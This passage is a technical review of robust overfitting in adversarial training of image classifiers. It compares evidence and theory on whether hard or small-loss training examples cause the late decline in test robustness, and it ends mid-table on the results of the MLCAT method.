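The gain is well above the 0.12 points that Dong and colleagues got from removing the same share under plain adversarial training. It is also surprising in a network this large, because Dong and colleagues found that removal helps less as networks grow. The reason may be that, for their removal curves, Lee and colleagues trained on every image until epoch 90 and only then removed the hard ones, so the network had already learned what it could from early training on them. Choosing how much to remove is also difficult, because the best share varies with the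 perturbation budget.

Some of the benefit of removing hard images may come from changing the mix of classes. The hardest CIFAR-10 images are concentrated in certain classes, mostly animals, so removing them also makes those classes rarer. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% of all images raised robust accuracy under A³ from 54.08% to 54.64%. Removing the hardest 10% of each class, which keeps the classes balanced, raised it only to 54.22%. Lee and colleagues conclude that balancing the removals makes them less effective. It is also possible that most of this small gain depends on which classes lose images rather than how hard the individual images are.

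### Training on hard images alone

Liu and colleagues trained separate ResNet-18s on the 10,000 easiest images, 10,000 random images, and the 10,000 hardest images. Every subset had 1,000 images per class, so class balance can't explain the differences. They tested each network on the whole test set, using the same ten-step PGD attack as in training, and tracked its performance through all 200 epochs.

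The network trained on random images showed the usual robust overfitting, but the test robustness of the one trained on the easiest images never declined. The network trained on the hardest images did little better than guessing on the test set. To check whether poor optimisation was to blame, Liu and colleagues trained for up to 600 epochs, lowered the learning rate and switched to a different optimiser, Adam, but none of these changes brought test performance much above guessing. Subsets of 20,000 images from SVHN, the house-number dataset, gave the same pattern.

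In training without an attack, the hardest images were far more useful. Lee and colleagues measured this contrast by training on the 10,000 easiest or 10,000 hardest images at several budgets. They report robust accuracy under A³ but do not state which checkpoint they evaluated.

| Training budget | Easy images: clean | Easy images: robust | Hard images: clean | Hard images: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
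| None (ordinary training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

A network trained on the hard images classifies unattacked images almost as accurately as one trained on the easy images. Under attack at the usual budget of 8/255, its accuracy falls below the 10% expected from guessing. An attacker with this budget can evidently destroy, in new images, whatever features the network uses to classify the hard ones.

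Hard images are useless alone, but they may not do harm alongside easier ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting with the 10,000 easiest images and adding harder ones in steps of 10,000, up to the full training set. Adding images improved the best test robustness, but the networks kept the benefit only with early stopping. They conclude that simply removing hard images is not the best policy, although they hold that fitting these images late in training causes robust overfitting.

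This seems to contradict the finding that removing a large share of CIFAR-10 barely hurts the best checkpoint. The choice of attack may explain much of the difference, since Liu and colleagues used PGD for these curves and Dong and colleagues used AutoAttack. When Dong and colleagues also evaluated their own networks with PGD, the full training set often gave better results than the reduced one. Under AutoAttack, the two gave similar results or the reduced set did better.

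### Whether the network memorises them

To fit a hard image, the network may have to rely on details peculiar to that image. A common measure of this kind of memorisation compares networks that did and did not train on example i:

$$\text{mem}(i)=P\big(f(x_i)=y_i \mid i\ \text{in training set}\big)-P\big(f(x_i)=y_i\mid i\ \text{left out}\big).$$

The probabilities are over repeated training runs. A value near 1 means that the network classifies the image correctly only if the image was in its training set, and a value near 0 means that it can learn to do so from the other images. Computing this for every image would take an enormous number of training runs, so Lee and colleagues tested groups of images instead. They trained one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another without the 5,000 hardest, then attacked both networks on those 5,000.

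The network trained on the hard images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while the other network got 0%. But a network that had never seen the 5,000 easiest images still classified a substantial share of them correctly under attack. The networks were trained for 200 epochs, and Lee and colleagues do not say which attack or checkpoint they used.

The 0% is partly to be expected, because the ranking selects images that the network gets wrong for most of a run even while training on them. Leaving out all 5,000 together also removes hard images that resemble one another, which could lower the score further than leaving them out one at a time would. The 100% is more informative, because it shows that the network can fit the attacked versions of all these images even though training on the other 45,000 does not help it classify them.

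Memorisation is not harmful in itself, since a network could memorise 5,000 unusual images without changing how it treats any others. The evidence of harm comes from the removal experiments, and the memorisation test offers a plausible explanation of what the network is doing when the harm occurs.

### Whether the labels are to blame

Dong and colleagues inspected the hard images and rejected the explanation that they are simply mislabelled, a problem that cleaning the dataset would fix. They also point out that label errors make up only a marginal share of benchmark datasets. Their experiments support this view, because overfitting under plain adversarial training vanished only after they removed about 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, far more than are mislabelled.

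*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) focuses more on the labels. It ranks training images by their adversarial loss in a Wide ResNet and in a ResNet-18, and reports a Kendall rank correlation of 0.78 between the two. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 89% of image pairs, the same image is harder for both networks. The images with the highest losses are difficult to recognise. The paper suggests that their labels may be wrong and that such noisy labels lead to robust overfitting.

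The two positions are closer than they sound. A training label assigns all the probability to one class. If people might call a blurred animal either a cat or a dog, labelling it "cat" isn't an error, but it expresses more certainty than the image supports. Liu and colleagues describe their hardest images as varied and untypical of their class, with some ambiguous and a few mislabelled. An attack can add to the ambiguity. When Dong and colleagues perturbed images by up to 16/255, twice the usual budget, hard images took on visible features of the class that the network wrongly predicted, while easy images still looked like their own class.

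Lee and colleagues tested directly how much the labels of hard images contribute by giving the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images random labels from the start of training. They compared the result with leaving those images unchanged and with removing them. All figures are for the final network, and robust accuracy is measured under A³.

| 5,000 hardest images | Plain: clean | Plain: robust | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust |
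|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept with their own labels | 86.82% | 46.07% | 84.83% | 46.69% |
| Given random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% | 82.11% | 46.15% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% | 84.71% | 48.78% |

Under plain adversarial training, giving the hard images random labels lowered clean accuracy by 4.51 points but robust accuracy by only 0.40 points. Removing the images raised robust accuracy by 2.74 points. So by the end of training, the hard images hurt robustness about as much with their own labels as with random ones. By contrast, when the 5,000 easiest images were given random labels, robust accuracy declined steadily during training.

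These are final networks, so the gain from removal is measured against a network that has already overfitted. The 48.81% is still about three points below the 51.80% that Lee and colleagues report for their baseline in the earlier comparison, so removing a tenth of the images seems to have prevented only part of the overfitting. This agrees with the removal curves of Dong and colleagues, where overfitting under plain adversarial training disappeared only once about 30% of the images had been removed.

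Dong and colleagues also propose a way that ambiguous images could reduce robustness on other images. If an attack adds convincing aeroplane features to an ambiguous image of a ship, training forces the network to label those features "ship", which may make it worse at recognising real aeroplanes under attack. To test this, they trained the best checkpoint of an adversarially trained network for another 30 epochs, using attacks that pushed nearly every image towards one chosen class.

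When the attacks aimed at "aeroplane", robust test accuracy on aeroplanes was significantly lower than when they aimed at another class, while accuracy on the other classes was about the same. Attacks aimed at cars or ships had the same effect on those classes. When the extra training used only the easier images, the difference was insignificant. The experiment shows that hard images can do this kind of damage. But ordinary adversarial training does not aim its attacks at one class, so the experiment does not show how much of normal robust overfitting this damage explains.

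## Why training on easy examples might generalise better

The removal experiments suggest that hard examples damage test robustness late in adversarial training, but they do not show how. Most of the proposed mechanisms come from theorems about models far simpler than a ResNet-18. In one, a linear classifier trained on hard data learns a less accurate direction. In another, fitting uncertain labels forces a network's output to change more steeply. Other researchers suggest that the network memorises details of hard images, or that it forgets robust features it had learned. A good explanation has to account for why the decline happens late and why it barely occurs in ordinary training.

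### A linear classifier trained on hard data

Liu and colleagues begin with logistic regression on two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes a score w·x and predicts the label that matches its sign. The attacker may move each point by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm, and the best attack moves it straight towards the decision boundary.

They prove that if the training data can be separated even under attack, adversarial training converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier:

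$$\hat w=\arg\min_w \|w\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

This classifier leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest training points. Those nearest points have the highest loss, so only the hardest examples determine the classifier's direction. Deleting a point far from the boundary does not change the classifier.

The budget ε does not appear in this formula. An attack brings every point closer to the boundary by the same distance, so the direction with the widest gap stays the same. Adversarial and ordinary training therefore give the same direction in this model, and ε matters only at test time. The model can explain why a flaw in the classifier lowers accuracy more under attack, but not why adversarial training would produce a worse classifier.

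Liu and colleagues measure that flaw using data drawn from K groups of differing difficulty. A point in group k is x = y r_k η + z, where η is a unit vector along the true direction between the classes and z is standard Gaussian noise in every dimension. A small r_k means the two classes overlap heavily, which makes the group hard. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that in real networks, hard images tend to lie closer to the decision boundary, since a smaller perturbation changes the prediction.

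Suppose that the classifier trains only on points from group l and then faces attacked test points from all groups, with group k making up a share p_k. Its expected error is

$$R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad g(r_l)=\sqrt{C_1-\frac{1}{C_2r_l^2+o(r_l^2)}} .$$

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. g(r_l) is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and η, so it equals 1 when the learned direction is perfect. Along the learned direction, a test point from group k lies on average r_k g(r_l) from the boundary, on the correct side. The attack reduces this distance by ε, and the classifier errs when the noise exceeds the remaining distance. C₁ and C₂ do not depend on r_l or ε, so g rises with r_l. Easier training data therefore gives a better direction and a lower error.

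A rough calculation shows why. When the number of dimensions m is much larger than the number of training points n, the learned direction is close to the sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label. The class means add up to a vector of length n r_l along η, while the noise adds up to a length of about √(nm) in other directions. This gives

$$g(r_l)\approx\frac{n r_l}{\sqrt{n^2r_l^2+nm}}=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{1+n r_l^2/m}} .$$

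For a given m, the quality of the direction here depends only on the product n r_l². Four times as many points at r = 2 would give as good a direction as the original number at r = 4. In this model, each hard example carries less information than an easy one, but it does not mislead the classifier.

The theorem also compares only training sets drawn entirely from one group, whereas the question for small-loss selection is whether to include hard examples alongside easy ones. By the same rough calculation, even in this model, adding an equal number of moderately hard points (r = 2) to a set of easy ones (r = 4) raises the signal-to-noise ratio by about 6%, while adding very hard points (r = 1) instead lowers it by about 12%.

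Two other features limit what the theorem can explain. It requires the dimension m to exceed roughly 10 n log n for n training examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with only 3,072 colour values each. When m is this large, every training point ends up exactly on the margin, so the result does not come from a few hard points determining the boundary. The theorem also describes a fully trained classifier, with no equivalent of a best checkpoint, so it cannot explain why test robustness first rises and then falls.

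### Whether the difference always grows with the attack

Suppose a hard group with r = 2 and an easy group with r = 4 are equally common, and let g(r) = √(1 − 1/r²), which sets both constants to 1 and ignores the remainder. Training on the hard group gives g = 0.866, and training on the easy group gives g = 0.968. At ε = 1, the classifier trained on hard data misclassifies 23.2% of the hard test points and 0.7% of the easy ones, an average of 11.9%. The classifier trained on easy data misclassifies 17.5% of the hard points and 0.2% of the easy ones, an average of 8.8%.

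| Attack budget ε | Error after training on hard group | Error after training on easy group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 8.8% | 3.1 |
| 3.4 | 71.3% | 62.3% | 9.0 |
| 7 | 99.99% | 99.96% | 0.03 |

The difference grows with ε at first, peaks near ε = 3.4, and has almost vanished by ε = 7, where both classifiers fail on nearly every example. This contradicts a corollary in the paper, which states that the difference always grows with ε.

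The mistake is in the proof, which measures how quickly the error falls as r_l rises. This rate depends on the height of the normal curve at r_k g(r_l) − ε, and raising ε moves that point towards the peak only while r_k g(r_l) − ε is positive. Liu and colleagues infer that this quantity is positive because the training data is separable under attack. But separability concerns only the training points, and in high dimensions a classifier can separate those by a much wider margin than it achieves on new points. With 1,000 training points at r = 2, the theorem requires about 70,000 dimensions. The paper's formulas then give a training margin of more than 8, so the training data would still be separable under an attack budget of 7.

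The corollary therefore also requires ε to be below r_k g(r_l) for every test group and both training groups. In the example, this means ε < 1.73. The condition is equivalent to both classifiers getting more than half of every group right under attack. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the difference keeps growing as ε rises somewhat above this bound.

Deep networks show a similar rise and fall. Lee and colleagues trained one network on only easy images and another on only hard ones. The networks' accuracy differed by 0.9 percentage points without attacks, 39.5 at an attack budget of 2/255, 42.5 at 4/255 and 30.9 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the network trained on hard images had little accuracy left to lose.

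### Fitting noisy labels makes a network steeper

For nonlinear models, Liu and colleagues bound how steep the network must be and treat steepness as a proxy for vulnerability. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

$$|f(x_1)-f(x_2)|\le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|\quad\text{for all } x_1,x_2 .$$

If a network with Lipschitz constant L = 10 outputs 0.5 for an image, and positive outputs mean class +1, then no perturbation shorter than 0.05 can change the prediction. A small L therefore guarantees some robustness, but a large L does not prove that an attack will succeed.

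Their theorem builds on the law of robustness, a 2021 result about how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data smoothly. The law assumes isoperimetry, a property of certain high-dimensional distributions under which any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant on most inputs:

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

The constant c depends on the distribution. If the labels are partly random, the chance that a nearly constant function matches the randomness in n labels is about exp(−nm/L²), ignoring constants. A model with b parameters can represent roughly e^b meaningfully different functions. One of them can be expected to match only if b is at least about nm/L², so L must be at least about √(nm/b). To fit the noise while keeping L moderate, the model needs about nm parameters, m times as many as it needs just to fit the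 data.

On CIFAR-10, nm is about 154 million, and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the bound is around 3.7 before constants. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, note that if images occupy a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel values, the relevant dimension is that of the surface. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the distributional assumption and obtains a weaker bound of √(n/b), about 0.07 here.

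Liu and colleagues extend the law to adversarial training on a single group of examples. They measure the difficulty of group l by its label noise σ_l², the average variance of the label once the input is known. If inputs of a certain kind have the label +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in the rest, the variance is 0.36. If the labels are evenly split, it is 1. For a network with many parameters, their bound is approximately

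$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\gamma}{2^7}\sqrt{\frac{nm}{c\,b\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}},\qquad \gamma=\sigma_l^2+h(C,\varepsilon)^2-C .$$

C is the mean squared error on the attacked training data. W limits the range of the parameters, and J limits how fast the output changes with them. The quantity h(C, ε) is how far attacks can shift the output at a training point, taking the smallest value over both directions, all training points and all parameters that achieve a training loss of C or less. The bound holds with high probability, and only when γ is positive, meaning the network has fitted the data more closely than the label noise would justify.

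With C = 0.1 and h ignored, γ is 0.26 for the 90–10 group and 0.9 for the noisier, evenly split group, whose bound is about 3.5 times as high. Fitting arbitrary labels on similar inputs requires the output to swing between +1 and −1 over short distances.

This could also explain the timing. When training uses all groups, the highest of the group bounds applies. Suppose an easy group has label noise of 0.1 and a hard group 0.6. Early in training, with losses of 0.05 and 0.9, only the easy group has a positive γ, of 0.05. Late in training, when both losses have fallen to 0.01, γ is 0.09 for the easy group and 0.59 for the hard one, so the bound rises sharply once the network begins to fit the hard group.

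In a 2025 conference presentation, Liu and colleagues summarise the theorem as a bound that rises with label noise, closer fitting and the attack budget ε. But the bound hardly depends on ε for networks that can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly, and these are the networks in which robust overfitting occurs. An attack that pushes the output a distance h away from the label adds at least h² to the squared error, so h² cannot exceed the training loss of any parameters considered in the definition of h. For these networks, h is therefore close to zero at every budget, and γ reduces to σ_l² − C. The theorem gives a reason why fitting noisy examples is harmful, but not why it is more harmful under larger attacks.

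The theorem also has a limited scope because it treats difficulty as label noise. This suits ambiguous images, which two people might reasonably label differently, but not unusual images with an obvious label, such as a ship photographed from an odd angle, which may be equally hard to learn.

### What the Lipschitz estimates measure

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds for ResNet-18s, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The bounds are in units of 10⁴.

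| Training budget (ℓ∞) | Easiest images | Random images | Hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.9 | 29.0 | 72.4 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 80.0 | 117.6 |
| 8/255 | 14.5 | 93.6 | 567.2 |

At the usual budget, the estimate for the hardest images was 39 times the estimate for the easiest. The order was the same under ℓ2 attacks, although the estimate for hard images fell slightly, from 80.1 to 77.6, when the budget rose from 0.75 to 1. In a network trained on all the images, the estimate stayed close to the easy-image network's early in training and approached the hard-image network's late in training, as the theorem would suggest.

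The experiment supports the theorem less than it seems to, because the theorem gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and the experiment estimates an upper bound. The true constant lies between the two, so a network with a higher upper bound is not necessarily steeper. Liu and colleagues repeated each estimate 20 times and found little variation, but the repeats capture only randomness in the estimation method, not differences between training runs.

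The estimates also don't measure test robustness. Even with the lowest figure at 8/255, about 145,000, the output could change by 145 when the input moves by 0.001. A figure this high doesn't guarantee any robustness to realistic attacks, yet networks trained on easy images do resist many of them.

The scale of the scores could also account for part of the 39-fold difference, because a network that has to fit hard images may produce larger scores. Von Berg and colleagues point out that multiplying a classifier's scores by a constant changes its Lipschitz constant but none of its predictions. Making all scores ten times larger, for example, makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger but leaves robustness unchanged.

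As an alternative, von Berg and colleagues use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier puts in a different class:

$$S(f)=\mathbb E_x\big[\inf\{\|x-z\|_2 : f(z)\ne f(x)\}\big].$$

Rescaling the scores leaves this distance unchanged. They prove a version of the law of robustness for it: a classifier that fits noisy data with about as many parameters as examples must have low stability. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had higher stability, and stability rose with test accuracy. Comparing the stability of networks trained on easy and hard images would test the proposed mechanism better than comparing Lipschitz bounds, provided the comparison also accounted for whether the predictions were correct.

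A recent attempt to connect the law to robust generalisation doesn't fill this gap either. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove that the difference between the robust loss on new data and on training data is at least

$$\sigma^2-\Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\varepsilon\Big)^2,$$

where σ² is the label noise, R̂₀ is the squared error on unattacked training data and L limits the Lipschitz constant. With σ² = 0.36 and R̂₀ = 0.01, the guaranteed difference is 0.32 when Lε is 0.1, and zero when Lε is 0.5. More label noise raises the guaranteed difference, which supports the idea that fitting noise is costly. But a larger Lipschitz constant lowers it, because a steeper network may also have a high robust loss on its training data. The result therefore doesn't show that steeper networks generalise worse. It covers only squared loss, and More and colleagues leave experiments to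 future work.

### Memorising features that only help in training

The linear classifier with which Lee and colleagues explain why attacks affect hard examples more also shows how strongly each example pulls on the classifier during training. The size of an example's gradient is the probability given to the wrong class multiplied by the length of the input. Take a hard example with margin d₁ and an easy one with a larger margin d₂, both with inputs of about the same length. Under an attack that reduces each margin by ε, their gradients differ in proportion to

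$$D(\varepsilon)=s(\varepsilon-d_1)-s(\varepsilon-d_2),\qquad s(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

They prove that D(ε) is greater than D(0) whenever 0 < ε < (d₁ + d₂)/2. With the earlier margins of 1 and 4, the difference rises from 0.25 without an attack to 0.45 at ε = 1, peaks at 0.64 at ε = 2.5, and falls back to 0.25 at ε = 5.

Without an attack, the hard example's gradient is 15 times the easy one's, but at ε = 1 it is only about 11 times. An attack therefore makes the gradients of hard examples larger in absolute terms while slightly reducing their share of the total. The theorem also does not show whether these larger gradients do any harm.

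To address this, Lee and colleagues construct a second model in which images have three kinds of features. The table gives the average value of each feature for an image with label y, where μ is positive and β lies between 0 and 1. Features that are present also have random noise.

| Feature | Ordinary image | Hard image in training | New hard image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | μy | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust (many) | βμy | βμy | βμy |
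| Memorisation | 0 | μy | βμy |

The attacker can shift a feature by ε, which is larger than βμ but smaller than μ. This can reverse the average of a non-robust feature but not of a robust one. Adversarial training therefore gives the non-robust features no weight. It does give weight to the memorisation feature, which withstands attacks on the training images but fails on new images.

After training on M ordinary images and H hard ones, the weights are

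$$w_{\text{robust}}=\frac{M}{\sqrt{M^2+H^2}},\qquad w_{\text{memorisation}}=\frac{H}{\sqrt{M^2+H^2}} .$$

As H grows, weight moves from the robust feature to the memorisation feature. Theorem 6 in the paper states that accuracy on new ordinary images then falls, both with and without an attack. With b for the bias, a constant that the classifier adds to its score, robust accuracy on these images is

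$$A=1-\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\mu-\varepsilon+t)+\Phi(\mu-\varepsilon-t)\big],\qquad t=\frac{b\sqrt{M^2+H^2}}{M} .$$

Setting ε to zero gives the clean accuracy. Theorem 7 concerns new hard images, for which βμ replaces μ and H replaces the M in the denominator. As H increases, clean accuracy on these images rises and robust accuracy falls. Together, the theorems imply that every additional hard image lowers robustness. Overall clean accuracy can still rise, and by an approximate calculation it does when H³ ≤ βM³. These results match the removal experiments, in which dropping the hardest images raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

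However, much of the result follows from the assumptions. Hard images are defined as having no robust feature, so they cannot teach the classifier anything that withstands an attack on new images. Lee and colleagues support this assumption with experiments described above, such as the failure of adversarial training on hard images alone. Those experiments suggest that the hardest images contribute little to robustness by themselves, but do not show that they have no robust features at all.

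The harm to other images also depends on the bias b. If b is zero, so is t, and H drops out of the formula. The proofs assume that b is not zero, but the two classes in the model are mirror images of each other, so the data give no reason for a non-zero bias. The harm can be small even when b is not zero. With μ = 2, ε = 1 and b = 0.5, adding one hard image for every four ordinary ones lowers robust accuracy on ordinary images from 81.2% to 81.1%. By comparison, dropping the hard images in the removal experiment with the same proportion raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points.

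The model omits a more plausible way for memorisation to cause harm. An attacker could shift an ordinary image's memorisation feature away from zero and exploit the weight the classifier has placed on it. The formulas rule this out because they let the attacker alter only features an image already has. Allowing this shift would make memorisation harmful even without a bias, but adversarial training would then also discourage it. Training would keep weight on the memorisation feature only if hard images made up more than ε/μ of the training set, which is half in the example above.

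The model also implies that removing every hard image is best. But in Lee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy improved until they had removed about the hardest 20% of images, then declined as they removed more. They say this may be because real images don't divide cleanly into ordinary and hard ones.

### Forgetting robust features

Dong and colleagues conjecture that robust overfitting occurs when the network loses robust features it learned earlier, because attacks on ambiguous images lead it to associate one class's features with another class's label. In the memorisation model, by contrast, overfitting results from what the network adds late in training.

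The conjecture would explain why robust overfitting starts late in training. Attacks follow the network's own gradients, so they can add recognisable features of another class only once the network relies on such features, and by then it is already fairly robust. Earlier in training, attacked images would contain less that could mislead it. The conjecture would also explain why ordinary training largely avoids this problem, since it never puts one class's robust features under another class's label.

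Dong and colleagues support this with an experiment in which attacks aimed at one class did clear harm only when hard images were included. They ran it on the three classes on which the network was most robust, since robustness could fall furthest there. They also ran a version that started from a network with ordinary training. In that version, attacks aimed at a class lowered clean accuracy on it, again mainly when hard images were included, so mislabelled features can damage ordinary recognition as well as robustness.

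A further experiment suggests that hard images interfere mostly between classes that look alike. Dong and colleagues added a few hundred hard images to an easy training set of 10,000 and measured how much ten-step PGD overstated robustness compared with AutoAttack. The overstatement grew substantially when they added hard images of aeroplanes and ships, which often share a plain blue background, but not when they added aeroplanes and horses. The experiment tested the reliability of PGD, not robust overfitting, but the result fits the idea that ambiguous images blur the features of particular classes.

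In Lee and colleagues' Wide ResNet, robust accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images did not change while test robustness fell. This is harder to reconcile with forgetting, because a network that lost its robust features should also become less robust on the easy training images that display them most clearly. But the network may already have memorised enough about those images to classify them without the lost features. Forgetting and memorisation would then be occurring together, and could not be distinguished by accuracy on the training set.

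## The opposing case: small-loss examples cause robust overfitting

Yu and colleagues sorted training images by their current adversarial loss, not by their record over a whole run, and concluded that small-loss examples cause robust overfitting. They reason that an attack during training should produce images that are hard for the network to classify. As the network becomes more robust, an attack of the same strength leaves more images easy to classify. In their view, the network learns nothing about resisting attacks from images it still fits easily under a strong attack, and further training on them leads to overfitting. If they are right, small-loss selection keeps the examples that cause robust overfitting.

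### Losses under weak and strong attacks

Yu and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at seven perturbation budgets, from 0 (ordinary training) to 10/255, and tested each network at its own training budget. Late in training, test robustness declined markedly at large budgets and did not decline at small ones. They also counted how many training examples fell into each range of loss. Most examples had small losses under a weak attack, while a strong attack produced a considerable share of both small and large losses. They found the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a Wide ResNet, and under ℓ2 attacks.

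In this comparison, large losses are common only where overfitting occurs, so the large-loss examples might be causing it. But a strong attack should produce large losses, so the cause could instead be the examples whose losses unexpectedly stay small. The sweep alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because raising the budget makes every image harder at once.

### Removing examples by their current loss

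To separate the two, Yu and colleagues fixed the budget at 8/255 and removed examples whose losses fell within a given range. They began removing small-loss examples in the first epoch but waited until epoch 100 to remove large-loss examples, to keep the optimisation stable. Removing small-loss examples stopped test robustness from falling late in training, while with large-loss examples removed it still fell about as much as usual. Both results held on the other datasets, on the larger network and under ℓ2 attacks.

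Small-loss examples can include images that the network misclassifies. For CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues settled on a loss threshold of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 22% for the correct class. A picture of a cat therefore counts as small-loss if the network gives it a 25% probability of being a cat and a 60% probability of being a dog. For CIFAR-100, the threshold is 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, compared with 1% for an even guess among the 100 classes.

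Selection is also repeated in every batch. An image drops out when its loss falls below the boundary and returns if its loss rises again, so the network can't fit any image much more closely than the boundary allows. This includes images that rank as hard over the whole run. The experiment therefore shows that overfitting depends on some images reaching low losses, but not which ones.

Yu and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting the small-loss examples into those that already had small losses before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those that reached them only afterwards. When they removed each group separately, they found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. This timing matches the late learning of hard images that Lee and colleagues observed, but Yu and colleagues attribute it to attacks becoming too weak for an increasingly robust network. Their remedy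 still treats both groups alike.

Lin, Yu and colleagues found a similar split in ordinary training, where "small" meant a loss below 0.2 (*On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, 2023). The table shows a ResNet-18's final test error on CIFAR-10 after they removed different small-loss images, starting at the learning-rate cut.

| Images removed | Final test error |
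|---|---|
| None | 4.84% |
| All small-loss images | 4.63% |
| Only those with small losses before the cut | 5.57% |
| Only those that reached small losses after it | 4.42% |

The early small-loss images were useful and the late ones were slightly harmful. The network also retained the late ones unusually well, since their average loss rose by only about 0.01 after they left the training set. However, the benefits are small, and the 4.63% figure had a standard deviation of 0.19 points across three runs, nearly as large as the improvement.

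Lin and colleagues also tested removing small-loss images in adversarial training, with both PGD and AutoAttack. From epoch 100 onwards, they dropped every CIFAR-10 image whose loss was below 1.5. They measured this loss on the clean image, after finding that about 90% of the images with the smallest clean losses were also among those with the smallest adversarial losses.

| | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
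|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.33% | 45.16% | 48.02% | 42.70% |
| Small-loss images removed | 55.48% | 52.52% | 42.87% | 32.90% |

Under PGD-20, removal reduced the drop in robustness between the best and last checkpoints from 7.2 points to 3.0. Under AutoAttack, it increased the drop from 5.3 points to 10.0 and left the final network almost ten points less robust than the plain one. On CIFAR-100, removal reduced the AutoAttack drop from 5.4 points to 2.8, but the final network was again less robust. Lin and colleagues suggest that removal discards useful information. They also found that higher boundaries improved the PGD results but could make the network more vulnerable to AutoAttack.

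This weakens the original removal experiment considerably. Yu and colleagues do not say which attack they used for their removal curves. If it was PGD, AutoAttack might have revealed a decline that the curves do not show. A clean loss below 1.5 is also a very broad criterion, since most clean images will meet it if the network classifies over 80% of them correctly.

A related result concerns catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step training. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports that discarding low-loss examples prevented the collapse. Its explanation, similar to that of Yu and colleagues, is that a low-loss attacked image has so little adversarial content that training on it is like training on a clean image with random noise. But excluding the highest-loss examples also eased the collapse, so the experiment doesn't show that small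 losses in particular are the cause.

### Raising small losses instead of removing them

Yu and colleagues did not want to discard small-loss examples permanently, because adversarial training needs a lot of data. Their remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps these examples and raises their loss. Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack every image in the batch with PGD and compute its adversarial loss ℓ_i.
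2. If ℓ_i is at least the minimum ℓ_min, leave it unchanged.
3. If ℓ_i is below ℓ_min, replace it with an adjusted, larger loss.
4. Average the losses and update the network once.

ℓ_min is 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. There are two versions of step 3. Loss scaling multiplies a small loss by ℓ_min/ℓ_i, which brings it to exactly ℓ_min. The training step treats this factor as a constant, so the practical effect is to multiply the image's gradient. The table applies it to the invented batch of six images used earlier to illustrate selection. The last column shows the reverse operation, dividing by the factor, which Yu and colleagues used as a check.

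| Image | Adversarial loss | Factor, scaling up | Share of weight, scaling up | Share of weight, scaling down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 7.5 | 49.2% | 3.3% |
| B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| C | 0.9 | 1.7 | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| D | 1.4 | 1.1 | 7.0% | 23.3% |
| E | 2.3 | 1 | 6.6% | 25.0% |
| F | 3.6 | 1 | 6.6% | 25.0% |

Scaling up gives image A, the easiest, almost half of the total weight, which is more than the smooth selection rule gave it. Judged by its weights, loss scaling is therefore a form of small-loss selection, even though Yu and colleagues designed it on the premise that small-loss examples do harm. They describe it as training on these examples with a larger learning rate, which they say prevents the network from fitting them.

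The other version, weight perturbation, changes the network's parameters instead. It computes the direction in parameter space that most increases the total loss of the small-loss examples, and takes a short step that way:

$$v=\gamma\,\|\theta\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\sum_{i:\,\ell_i\le\ell_{\min}}\ell_i(\theta).$$

The constant γ sets the step length to a small fraction of the length of the parameter vector θ. Each small-loss example contributes its loss at the shifted parameters, ℓ_i(θ + v), in place of ℓ_i(θ). To keep this loss low, the network has to classify the image correctly even when its parameters are shifted slightly, which makes it harder to fit the image through finely tuned parameter values. The step raises the combined loss of the small-loss examples, but doesn't guarantee that each example's loss reaches ℓ_min.

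The method builds on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020. AWP computes the weight perturbation from all the examples in the batch.

### What MLCAT achieved

The two versions gave very different results under AutoAttack. The table shows robust accuracy at the best and last checkpoints under the usual ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Plain, best / last | Loss scaling, best / last | Weight perturbation, best / last |
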